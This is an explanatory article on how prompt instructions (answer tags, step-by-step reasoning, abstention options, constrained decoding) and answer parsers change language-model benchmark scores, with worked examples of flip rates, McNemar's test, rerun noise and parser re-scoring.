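# How answer-format and reasoning instructions change language-model benchmark scores

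## What does a benchmark prompt ask for besides the answer?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators give a model the questions, compare its replies with the known answers and report the share it got right. Developers and buyers use these scores to compare models and track progress.

Evaluators usually add instructions to a benchmark question. They may tell the model to work through the problem first, put the answer between certain marks, reply in a machine-readable format, or say so when it does not know. These instructions can change the reply and sometimes the score. A *prompt variant* is one version of the instructions around a question, with the question unchanged.

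### From question to score

Take a question that anyone can check by hand:

> A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?
> A) 1 h 25 min  B) 1 h 35 min  C) 1 h 45 min  D) 1 h 55 min

The benchmark's files store this as a record containing the question, the options and the target, here the letter B. An evaluation program inserts the question and options into a template that contains the instructions. Some instructions may be in a system message, which comes before the user's message and applies to the whole exchange. The model then generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, and the reply ends when the model produces a stop signal or reaches the evaluator's length limit.

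The model's reply is text that can't be scored until a *parser* extracts the final answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this step as a second computation that starts after the model has finished. The parser can be a simple rule, a program or a second language model. In *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with true-or-false and whole-number answers, the parser searches for the phrase "Final Answer:" followed by a value of the right type. If the phrase is missing, it takes the last standalone value of that type in the reply. If there is no such value, the reply is called an *unparsed reply* and counts as wrong.

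A scoring rule then compares the extracted answer with the target. *Standard Scorers*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, lists several such rules. One accepts the target anywhere in the reply, another only at a set position (by default the end), and a third first extracts an answer with a search pattern. When the pattern finds nothing, the software marks the reply incorrect and records "invalid_response_format" as the reason. The reply adds zero to the accuracy, as a wrong answer does, so a model that correctly wrote "95 minutes" but gave no letter could score the same as one that chose C. The two results differ only in the recorded reason, which the headline score does not show.

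### Why evaluators add instructions

Prompts specify an answer format largely so that a parser can find the answer. Without a stated format, one model might answer the train question with "B", another with "95 minutes" and a third with a paragraph of subtraction that mentions three of the four options. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that evaluators extract answers from such text with search patterns and other rough methods, which can favor models that write in the expected style. Unless the evaluator publishes the extraction code and the replies, outsiders struggle to tell whether a model lost points for wrong answers or for using the wrong format. A clear format instruction at least gives every model the same format to follow.

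Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, commits in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* to using techniques that do not unfairly penalize answers that follow the prompt's instructions. These include clear prompts and robust answer extraction.

Some prompts also ask the model to write out its reasoning. Each token depends on the text before it, so the model can use any intermediate step it writes down to work out the next one. For example, a model calculating the time from 9:40 to 11:15 can write "9:40 to 10:40 is one hour" and then has to find only the remaining 35 minutes. Evaluators who want to measure a model's best performance therefore often ask for reasoning. Others have good reason to leave it out, because a one-letter reply is faster and cheaper, and a program that calls a model may need a single value it can store. Someone planning that kind of use would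 want scores obtained under the same restrictions.

### One question under four prompts

The table shows the train question under four prompt variants. The question and its options stay the same in every row.

| Prompt variant | Instruction added to the question | A reply that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with a tag | Think step by step. Then give the letter of your answer in this form: `<answer>X</answer>` | 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes. `<answer>B</answer>` |
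| Tag only | Give the letter of your answer in this form, and write nothing else: `<answer>X</answer>` | `<answer>B</answer>` |
| Reasoning in plain text | Think step by step, then say which option is right. | 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes, so it is option B. |
| Bare answer | Reply with the letter of the right option and nothing else. | B |

An *answer tag* is a marker that must enclose the model's final answer. Here it is an XML element, which has a named opening mark and a matching closing mark. "Think step by step" is a *reasoning instruction*, a request to work through the problem in the visible reply before answering. The tag-only and bare-answer prompts call for *direct answering*, in which the model gives its final answer without visible reasoning before it. A *freeform reply* is ordinary text with no required structure, as in the plain-text reasoning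 row.

The tag makes the answer easy to extract from a reply that includes reasoning, because the parser reads only the text between the two marks, but the model has to reproduce those marks correctly. A bare letter is just as easy to extract if the model writes nothing else. Plain-text reasoning is the hardest to parse by rule, since the reply may name option C, reject it and settle on B, or settle on C and then correct itself.

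None of the four prompts includes an "I don't know" option. A model answering in plain text can still write that it is unsure, which a human reader would understand, but a parser that accepts only the letters A to D would extract nothing.

Going from reasoning with a tag to a bare answer removes both the reasoning and the tag, so if accuracy falls, that comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible. The two middle rows of the table make it possible to separate them, because "tag only" removes just the reasoning and "reasoning in plain text" keeps the reasoning but removes the tag. Removing the tag also requires a different parser, so the second comparison does not fully isolate the tag's effect.

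### What published prompts look like

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores respond to typos, padding and rewording in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, it used a fixed system instruction that combines reasoning with an answer tag. The instruction directs the model to analyze the question and the options before responding. It then reads "You can do any reasoning", but the answer "MUST" go "inside the answer tag", with no other text on that line. A filter extracts only the option inside the tag, so the reasoning can be any length up to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Reasoning is permitted but not strictly required, so a reply with only the tagged answer would also comply.

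For its multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis uses a prompt that requires the last line of the reply to have the form "Answer: A". The prompt does not mention reasoning, so the model is free to reason or not. The parser looks for that line first and then tries fallback patterns, such as "answer is B" or a lone letter at the end. It takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. This format is between a tag and a freeform reply, because it has a marker to search for but no closing mark.

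A prompt labeled "chain-of-thought", meaning step-by-step reasoning in text, can also contain instructions that forbid such reasoning. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested seven model configurations with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Their chain-of-thought template adds "Let's think step by step." to the question. For ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the program then appends rules that allow only one capital letter and forbid any explanation, so a model that follows these rules answers directly. To address this, Manik and Wang ran a separate comparison in which the rules allow up to four short reasoning steps and require a final line with four hash signs and the letter.

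The limit on reply length also matters. Manik and Wang capped replies to multiple-choice questions at 256 tokens, less than a hundredth of the limit in Brittlebench. An instruction to reason helps little if the model reaches the limit before it answers.

### Visible reasoning and built-in thinking

So far "reasoning" has meant text in the reply. Many current models also have *built-in thinking*, which means their developers have trained them to reason in a separate phase before the visible reply. Such a model may work through the timetable at length and then show the user a single letter. The bare-answer prompt removes the visible working but may leave the thinking phase intact, so it doesn't guarantee that the model answers without reasoning.

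Evaluators sometimes write separate prompts for models with built-in thinking and models without it. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes a benchmark of 213 common-sense and trick questions with six options each. The standard prompt tells the model to think step by step and to finish with "Final Answer:" and a letter. For OpenAI's o-series, an early line of models with built-in thinking, the evaluators drop the request for step-by-step reasoning and also add a sentence forbidding extra formatting in the final answer.

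Settings outside the prompt can differ too. Artificial Analysis allows models without built-in thinking up to 16,384 output tokens and gives reasoning models the maximum their developers permit. It also uses a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, for reasoning models unless their developers recommend another value. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning, so it had to work things out mainly in its visible reply. A published score is hard to interpret without knowing these settings, because they change how the same prompt affects what a model can do before it answers.

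### Asking for a format and enforcing it

All four prompts in the table rely on the model to follow the required format, but it may omit the closing mark or add a sentence after the letter. *Constrained decoding* prevents this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the format. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) contrasts relying on the model to choose the right format with forcing it to comply.

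At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. The program then picks from the remaining tokens. If the format allows only a letter from A to D, the reply to the train question has to start with one of those letters, even if the model's most probable first token is "The", as in "The journey takes...". The method guarantees a readable answer but not a correct one, since B and C fit the format equally well.

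The format is often JSON, which stores data as named fields with values. A *schema* lists the fields a structured reply must contain, their order and their allowed values. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes JSON Schema, a language for writing schemas, as a key way to specify constraints. It also notes that OpenAI and other commercial providers support JSON Schema directly in their programming interfaces.

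A schema can include space for reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) uses one with two fields, the first for step-by-step reasoning and the second for the final answer. If the answer field came first, the model would have to choose a letter before writing any reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the choice. The paper also tests a design in which the model reasons in ordinary text and the constraint applies only once a trigger token appears. This design ends in the same machine-readable field but doesn't require the reasoning to be written in JSON.

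Enforcing a format can also introduce a mismatch between parts of an evaluation. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) calls the format that the prompt explicitly requires and the evaluation accepts the "expected output format". The rules that block tokens should match it. If the prompt encourages reasoning but the schema has room only for a letter, the model can output only a letter.

### Room to say "I don't know"

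An *abstention* is a reply in which the model declines to answer. The scoring rule determines whether abstaining makes sense. Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores zero, while a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so guessing has a higher expected score.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark of factual questions around this problem. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model sorts each reply into correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last category covers replies that state a lack of knowledge or ask for more context. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstained replies, the benchmark's main score is

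100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A right answer now adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention scores zero. If the train question were scored this way, a random guess would score ¼ − ¾ = −½ of a point on average, and a model would gain from answering only if its chance of being right were above one half.

A prompt with an instruction not to guess also needs an answer format that allows abstention. If the tag or schema permits only the letters A to D, a model that follows the format has to guess despite the instruction. Adding "unknown" as a permitted value solves this, as long as the parser accepts the word and the scoring rule treats it as an abstention.

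## How is the effect of a prompt change measured on the same questions?

The simplest way to measure the effect of a prompt change is to run the same questions under both variants and subtract one accuracy from the other. But two variants with equal accuracy can get different questions right, and a variant can score lower only because the model declined to answer more often. An evaluator has to compare the replies question by question to detect either.

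### Five measures and one table

Without the partially correct category of AA-Omniscience, each reply is correct, incorrect or an abstention, as in the grading prompt of *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Suppose one variant gives *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions on *N* questions. Three measures describe that variant alone:

- accuracy = *c* / *N*
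- abstention rate = *a* / *N*
- attempted accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Two more compare variant A with variant B. A *flip* is a question answered correctly under one variant and not under the other. Let *L* (losses) be the number of questions correct only under A, *G* (gains) the number correct only under B, and *M* the number on which both variants yield the same final answer, counting two abstentions as the same:

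- flip rate = (*L* + *G*) / *N*
- answer agreement = *M* / *N*

Here is an invented example with 200 questions and no unparsed replies. Each row covers the questions with one outcome under A and shows their outcomes under B.

| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Abstained under B | Total under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 108 | 10 | 12 | 130 |
| Wrong under A | 10 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
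| Abstained under A | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total under B | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

From variant A to variant B, accuracy falls from 65% to 60% and the abstention rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while attempted accuracy rises from 72.2% (130/180) to 75% (120/160). A is therefore better on accuracy and B on attempted accuracy, but they tie at 40 on the AA-Omniscience score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

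The inner cells explain the disagreement. The model attempted 154 questions under both variants and got 118 right under each, with ten correct answers lost and ten gained between A and B. The whole drop in accuracy therefore comes from the questions it attempted under only one variant. Under B it abstained on 26 questions that it had attempted under A, where it had answered 12 of them correctly. It also attempted six that it had declined under A and got two right. The net loss is ten correct answers, or five points. Attempted accuracy rose because the 26 dropped questions were hard for the model, which had answered only 46% of them correctly.

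Published scores show the same conflict between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, tested models on factual questions without web search. OpenAI's o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 abstained on more questions (13.3% against 1.9%) and led on attempted accuracy (64.3% against 58.2%). Attempted accuracy can also make a model that rarely answers look strong. GPT-5 mini scored 49.6% on it and GPT-5.1 scored 48.7%, but GPT-5 mini abstained on two thirds of the questions and got only 16.0% of all questions right, against 43.2% for GPT-5.1.

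### Flips and changed answers

In the invented example, *L* is 10 + 12 = 22 and *G* is 10 + 2 = 12, so the flip rate is 34/200, or 17%. The change in accuracy is (*G* − *L*) / *N*, or −5 points. Accuracy can change little even when many answers flip, because gains offset losses.

Research on compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run, shows how common it is for individual answers to change while accuracy barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2 points or less, even though 5% or more of the answers could change between right and wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same task. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. These studies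 changed the model and kept the prompt, but gains and losses can cancel out in the same way when the prompt changes.

The flip rate also misses some changes. A wrong answer that becomes an abstention is not a flip, because the model did not answer correctly either time. Counting every move between the three categories gives 52 questions, or 26%. This count still omits switches between two wrong answers, such as choosing C under one variant and D under the other when the right answer was B.

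Answer agreement includes such cases, but it can't be calculated from the table alone. The two variants' answers agree on the 108 questions that both got right and the 14 on which both abstained. On the 26 questions that both got wrong, the answers may differ. If 15 of those have the same wrong answer, *M* is 108 + 15 + 14 = 137 and answer agreement is 68.5%. Agreement could range from 61%, if none of the 26 match, to 74%, if all of them do.

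The same pair of runs therefore changed 17%, 26% or 31.5% of the results, depending on what counts as a change. Papers also differ in what they call a "flip". Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, count any changed answer as a flip, whether or not its correctness changed, which is closer to the definition that gives 31.5% than to the one that gives 17%.

Flip rate and answer agreement measure how much a prompt change alters the answers, but not whether it improves them. A variant that corrects 20 wrong answers has the same flip rate as one that makes 20 correct answers wrong. Two variants can also agree on every answer while both are wrong, so these measures must be reported with accuracy and abstention.

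### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for this kind of paired data, can help judge whether the five-point drop in the example is more than chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether a faster or smaller version of a language model has lost accuracy.

The test uses only the flips. The other 166 questions were correct under both variants or under neither, so they favor neither variant. If the two variants were equally accurate in general, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The question is then how often 34 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 12:

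*p* = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 12)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.12

Here C(34, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 34, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. Kübler and colleagues omit it because they test only whether a model got worse. A prompt change could help or hurt, so the two-sided version fits better.

A *p* of 0.12 means that equally accurate variants would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when *p* is below 0.05.

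The same test works for abstention. The model abstained only under B on 12 + 14 = 26 questions and only under A on 2 + 4 = 6. A split of 26 to 6 has a *p* of about 0.0005, which is strong evidence that variant B makes the model abstain more. The effect on accuracy is still uncertain because 14 of the 26 new abstentions replaced wrong answers and so did not lower accuracy.

The version above, called the exact test, tends to give fewer false positives than its threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. With a 5% threshold, the rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the *p*-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one medical data set with a split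 of 16 to 6, the exact test gave 0.053 and the mid-*p* test 0.035, on opposite sides of the usual threshold. For the accuracy change in the invented example, the mid-*p* value is about 0.09, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion.

A *p* of 0.12 does not show that the variants are equally accurate. The standard error of the accuracy difference (its typical chance variation) is

√{ [(*L* + *G*) / *N* − ((*G* − *L*) / *N*)²] / *N* } = √(0.1675 / 200) ≈ 2.9 points.

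The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from a drop of 10.7 points to a gain of 0.7. It includes both no effect and a drop twice as large as the one observed.

Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 4.8 points and a much wider interval. Pairing helps because both variants are tested on the same easy and hard questions, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing differences question by question for this reason. Published accuracies alone are not enough for a paired test, which requires the individual results, or at least *L* and *G*.

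To show that a prompt change makes no important difference, an evaluator first has to decide how small a difference counts as unimportant. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a margin of 2 points either way, an 80% chance of success and the flip rate in the example, it comes to

(2.4865 / 0.02)² × 0.17 ≈ 2,630 questions,

assuming that the true difference is zero. If the true difference is larger than zero, the number goes up. With 200 questions, then, an evaluator can't establish that two such variants are within 2 points of each other.

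### Noise between identical runs

The comparison so far uses one run of each prompt variant, but a model can answer the same question differently on another run. At temperatures above zero, the model samples tokens randomly, and a different token early in a reply can lead to a different final answer.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but often doesn't remove it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the identical command. Accuracy changed by only 0.02 points, but 1.31% of the questions, or roughly 330, flipped. They also ran the model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice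 questions, at a temperature of 0.3, which they had chosen to produce flips on about 20% of questions each time. The 17% flip rate in the invented example would not be unusual under those conditions.

Commercial services were sometimes much noisier. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each at temperature zero. GPT-4o gave the same parsed answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and it never produced the same full text all ten times. A small Llama model gave identical results when run on their own hardware without the usual methods for speeding up replies. They suspected that those methods caused the variation, but could not check this on commercial servers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It repeated each configuration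 ten times and found that scores still varied at temperature zero, in one case more than at 0.6.

McNemar's test allows for much of this noise. If the prompt variants are equally accurate, random changes between right and wrong answers are as likely to be gains as losses. This requires the noise to be independent across questions, which it would not be if a server fault spoiled half a run.

Random flips raise the flip rate and lower answer agreement, so even a prompt change with no effect would give a flip rate above zero and agreement below 100%. The evaluator therefore needs to run variant A twice and compare the two runs. If they agree on 70% of questions, then 68.5% agreement between A and B is unremarkable. If they agree on 95%, the same 68.5% suggests that the prompt has a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar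 check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

Rerunning B as well is useful because one variant may be noisier than the other. Atil and colleagues found that runs tended to agree less when replies were longer. A prompt that asks for reasoning produces longer replies than one that asks for a single letter, so rerunning only the single-letter prompt could understate or overstate the noise in the comparison.

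A rerun measures how much results vary when the prompt stays the same, so it can't separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of changing the wording at all. To do that, Yang and colleagues propose using a harmless paraphrase as the baseline. In one of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical questions before and after they swapped the patient's gender. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result alone is not evidence of gender bias. An evaluator who adds an answer tag could likewise compare the tagged prompt with a reworded one that has no tag.

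Repeated runs also make the accuracy comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between reruns of the same question

More reruns reduce the second part, but only more questions reduce the first. Wang found that the rerun part is typically larger in paired comparisons, so averaging over reruns can help a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over reruns lowers it to between 2 and 4.

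With several runs per variant, the evaluator first calculates, for each question, the share of runs that were right under A minus the share that were right under B. The effect on accuracy is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of questions. With three runs of 200 questions, *N* is still 200. Using 600 would make the result look more certain than it is, because replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

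### Seventeen prompts for thermodynamics

In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 33 multiple-choice questions on undergraduate thermodynamics with each of 17 prompts. Some prompts were short and plain, some asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model not to reason, and others assigned it a role or appealed to emotion. They ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7.

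Single runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.05 around that prompt's mean accuracy. Averaging three runs divides this by √3, which gives about 0.03. The prompts' mean accuracies ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, a gap of 0.18. Geißler and colleagues concluded that the prompts differed in accuracy, because this gap was much larger than 0.03.

That conclusion is probably right, but 0.03 is the wrong figure to judge this gap by, because it describes the chance variation in one prompt's mean. The difference between two prompts chosen in advance has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.04, so it would have to reach roughly 0.08 to stand out from chance variation. The gap between the best and worst of 17 prompts is larger still by chance alone, because it compares the luckiest and unluckiest results. The table shows the average gap if all the prompts were equally good and their three-run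 means varied by chance as in this study, following a normal distribution.

| Number of prompts tried | Average gap between best and worst, by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 17 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.14 |

Seventeen equally good prompts would thus have produced an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. The observed gap of 0.18 is well above that, so some of the prompts very likely did differ, but the average chance gap is still more than half its size. A gap of 0.18 is also only about six questions out of 33. The error estimate covers reruns of those same questions, so it gives little information about how the prompts would rank on other questions.

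The gap between the best and worst prompts measures how far someone could move a score by choosing the prompt, not the effect of any one instruction, such as a request to reason. Reports of this gap should always include the number of prompts tried. In this study, short plain prompts did about as well as several of the step-by-step ones, and prompts that told the model to eliminate options did worse. Testing every pair among 17 prompts would take 136 comparisons, and about seven would pass the 5% threshold even if all the prompts were equally good.

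The prompt that scores best in one comparison may also not score best in the next. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, using three small open models and five random subsets of the questions. The models always picked the most probable token, so the variation came from the choice of questions. With 200 questions per subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so on one to three of the five subsets, depending on the model and benchmark. For one model, a different prompt ranked first on each subset of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Clearly bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but the order of the good ones changed between subsets.

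The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it is likely to be too high. Testing that prompt again on new questions gives a fairer score. To measure the effect of one particular instruction, an evaluator can avoid the selection problem by choosing the two prompts to compare before seeing any scores.

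## How much of a score change comes from the way answers are read?

A question can flip between two prompt variants even if the model answers it correctly under both, because the parser may find the answer in only one of the replies. For any variant,

measured accuracy = true accuracy − share of replies that are right but scored wrong + share that are wrong but scored right.

These errors cancel out of the comparison if they are equally common under both variants, but often they are not, because a new format instruction changes what the parser has to find.

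### Right answers that score zero

The table shows five replies to the train question from the first section. The right option is B (1 h 35 min), and the prompt requires the letter in an answer tag.

| Problem | Reply | What a strict parser does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tag | 9:40 to 11:15 is 95 minutes, so it is option B. | Extracts nothing |
| Tag used twice | `<answer>C</answer>` No, 95 minutes is 1 h 35 min. `<answer>B</answer>` | Rejects the reply, or takes the first tag and reads C |
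| Extra words | `<answer>B, the second option</answer>` | Compares the whole phrase with "B" and finds no match |
| Another notation | `<answer>95 minutes</answer>` | Finds no match |
| Cut off | 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 10:40 to | Extracts nothing |

A more flexible parser could recover the first four answers, but not the last, because that reply hit the length limit before the model gave an answer.

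*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which measures how hints change a model's answers, shows that extra words in a reply can create a large false effect. In a synthetic test, a strict parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct without a hint and none of 400 with a wrong hint, an apparent loss of 38.5 points. But every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The hint had only changed how often the model included the marker. Once the researchers deleted the marker, the same parser marked all 800 replies correct.

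*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from one phase of the study because of a strict parser. The parser required the whole reply to be a single JSON value, but the model often wrote some prose first. All 309 of the model's invalid replies had this form, and a parser that read from the first opening brace to the last closing brace would have accepted 308 of them.

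In multilingual tests, parsers can misread numbers because notation differs between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a parser for math problems that treats every point as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, "1.000" means one thousand, but this parser would read it as 1.

Leading models still lose points because of how their answers are formatted. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, the scoring program compares answers by position, so one missing line can cause all the answers after it to be marked wrong. Lightly repairing the format of the same replies raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose replies were already correctly formatted gained nothing, so the repairs also changed the gaps between models.

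Among smaller open models, the rate of unreadable answers can vary widely. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on MMLU-Pro, a search-pattern parser failed to extract an answer from 1.3% of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 47.4% of those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If those replies count as wrong, parsing failures may account for much of the gap between the two models' scores.

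### Three accuracies from the same replies

Suppose a model gives 200 replies, of which 130 are correct. Twenty of the correct replies lack the required tag, and all the other replies have it. The accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats those 20.

| Treatment of untagged replies | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 110 / 200 | 55% |
| Read them leniently | 130 / 200 | 65% |
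| Exclude them | 110 / 180 | 61.1% |

If the same model also scores 65% with freeform replies, its *format gap* (freeform accuracy minus accuracy under the required format) is 10 points, zero or 3.9 points, even though its answers are the same in all three cases.

A program that discards any reply without a tag gets a usable right answer on 55% of the questions. An evaluator who wants to know whether the tag instruction made the model worse at answering the questions needs the 65% figure instead.

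Excluding the untagged replies is neutral only if they are as accurate as the tagged ones. Here all 20 untagged replies were right, compared with 61.1% of the tagged ones. If only 13 of the 20 had been right and the total were still 130 correct, excluding them would have given 117/180, or exactly 65%.

Excluding attempts with no readable answer can also make a model look better than it is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 attempts at math problems from five fine-tuned models. Their parser found no answer in 169 attempts, 149 of which had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The error rate is 4.25% without the 169 attempts and 10.72% if they count as failures. A more lenient parser would not remove this difference, because most of these replies probably stopped before giving an answer. Problems on which a model runs out of tokens are also likely to be harder than average, so excluding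 them overstates the model's accuracy.

### Kurt's re-scoring of stored replies

The cleanest way to measure a parser's effect is to apply several parsers to the same stored replies. Will Kurt did this in *Say What You Mean* (2024), using data from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), a paper that concluded that format restrictions harm performance. Kurt's company, .txt, sells structured-generation software, which relies on constrained decoding, so it had a commercial interest in disputing that conclusion.

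The task, called Last Letter, gives the model four names and asks it to join their last letters. For "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" the answer is NRDN. The prompt asked Llama 3 8B to reason step by step and end with "The final answer is" and the answer. Kurt scored the recorded replies in three ways, without running the model again:

| Parser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict pattern: "answer is" followed directly by four letters | 0.35 |
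| Claude 3 Haiku, the parser used in the original paper | 0.57 |
| Strict pattern plus four alternatives | 0.61 |

The strict pattern missed replies such as "The answer is AAA R" and "The final answer is: YOOI" because of the space in the first and the colon in the second. So changing how the replies were read changed accuracy by up to 26 points.

Kurt wrote the extra patterns after looking at the replies that the strict pattern had missed, so they might work less well on new data. Some of the recovered answers are also debatable. The model wrote one as "e-S-S-E", which a strict grader could reject because the letters are not joined. But a parser that extracts the wrong four letters will rarely match the target by chance, so most of the gain probably comes from correct answers. The result covers only one small model, one prompt and one task, so the parser's effect may not be typical. This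 result is separate from Kurt's new runs with matched prompts, which test the effect of the format itself.

Broader patterns for extracting answers are riskier on multiple-choice questions, where a stray letter has a good chance of matching the correct answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) notes that patterns not tied to a phrase such as "answer is" can pick up a number that the model mentioned but did not choose, although a manual check of its math replies found no such errors. Evaluators may have little choice but to use broader patterns with the smallest models. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), fallback rules supplied up to 55% of the extracted answers in some setups with models below 1.7 billion parameters. The study dropped any setup in which the parser could read fewer than half of the replies.

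Some evaluators use both pattern matching and a model to read answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) checks each multiple-choice reply against a series of patterns, then uses GPT-4o mini to identify the chosen letter. It gives priority to the model's reading and falls back on the pattern result.

Models also make extraction errors. In *LogicSkills* (2026), GPT-4o checked 100 extractions and flagged five as suspicious, and a person reviewed those five plus ten others. The reviewer found one ambiguous case and one clear error, in which the extractor kept an answer the model had later revised. The paper reports extraction accuracy of 98–99%, but no person reviewed the other 85 extractions. An error rate of 1% or 2% is small next to Kurt's 26 points, but it could matter when two prompt variants differ by only a point or two.

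### Scoring compliant replies separately

Long, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, proposed a way to separate format errors from wrong answers without reading every reply by hand. A program first checks whether each reply complies with the format. For a tag, it requires exactly one opening and one closing mark, with an answer of the right type between them. For *n* replies, the method then uses four quantities:

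- FI = 100 × (number of compliant replies) / *n*
- SysE = (number of replies that are both compliant and correct) / *n*
- TrueE = (number of correct replies, compliant or not) / *n*
- EstTrueE = SysE × 100 / FI

FI is the compliance rate in percent. SysE counts every non-compliant reply as wrong. TrueE is what an evaluator with a perfect parser would measure, and EstTrueE estimates it from the first two. In the example with 200 replies, FI is 90, SysE is 55%, TrueE is 65% and EstTrueE is 55 × 100/90 = 61.1%. The correction is therefore the same as excluding the non-compliant replies, and its error is

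EstTrueE − TrueE = (1 − FI/100) × (accuracy of compliant replies − accuracy of non-compliant replies).

In the example, this is 0.1 × (61.1 − 100) = −3.9 points. The estimate is accurate when nearly all replies comply, or when correct and incorrect replies are equally likely to comply.

The accuracy estimate can fail completely when few replies follow the requested format. When one prompt asked for the answer in triple quotation marks, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters complied on 0.03% of MMLU questions, and its estimated accuracy was 100%.

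Long and colleagues give a condition for trusting the estimate:

FI/100 ≥ 1 / (1 + *n* × (ε / (*t* × *s*))²)

Here ε is the acceptable error (5 points, or 0.05, in the paper), *s* is the standard deviation of the scores among compliant replies, and *t* is a statistical cutoff close to 2. For the 200 replies, the condition requires about 65% compliance, so 90% is enough. But its derivation treats the compliant replies as a random sample of all replies, so the condition guards against having too few compliant replies but not against their being untypical. If 40 of the 130 correct replies had lacked the tag instead of 20, compliance would be 80%, still above the requirement, which would then be 66%. Yet the estimate would be 90/160, or 56.3%, which is nearly 9 points too low.

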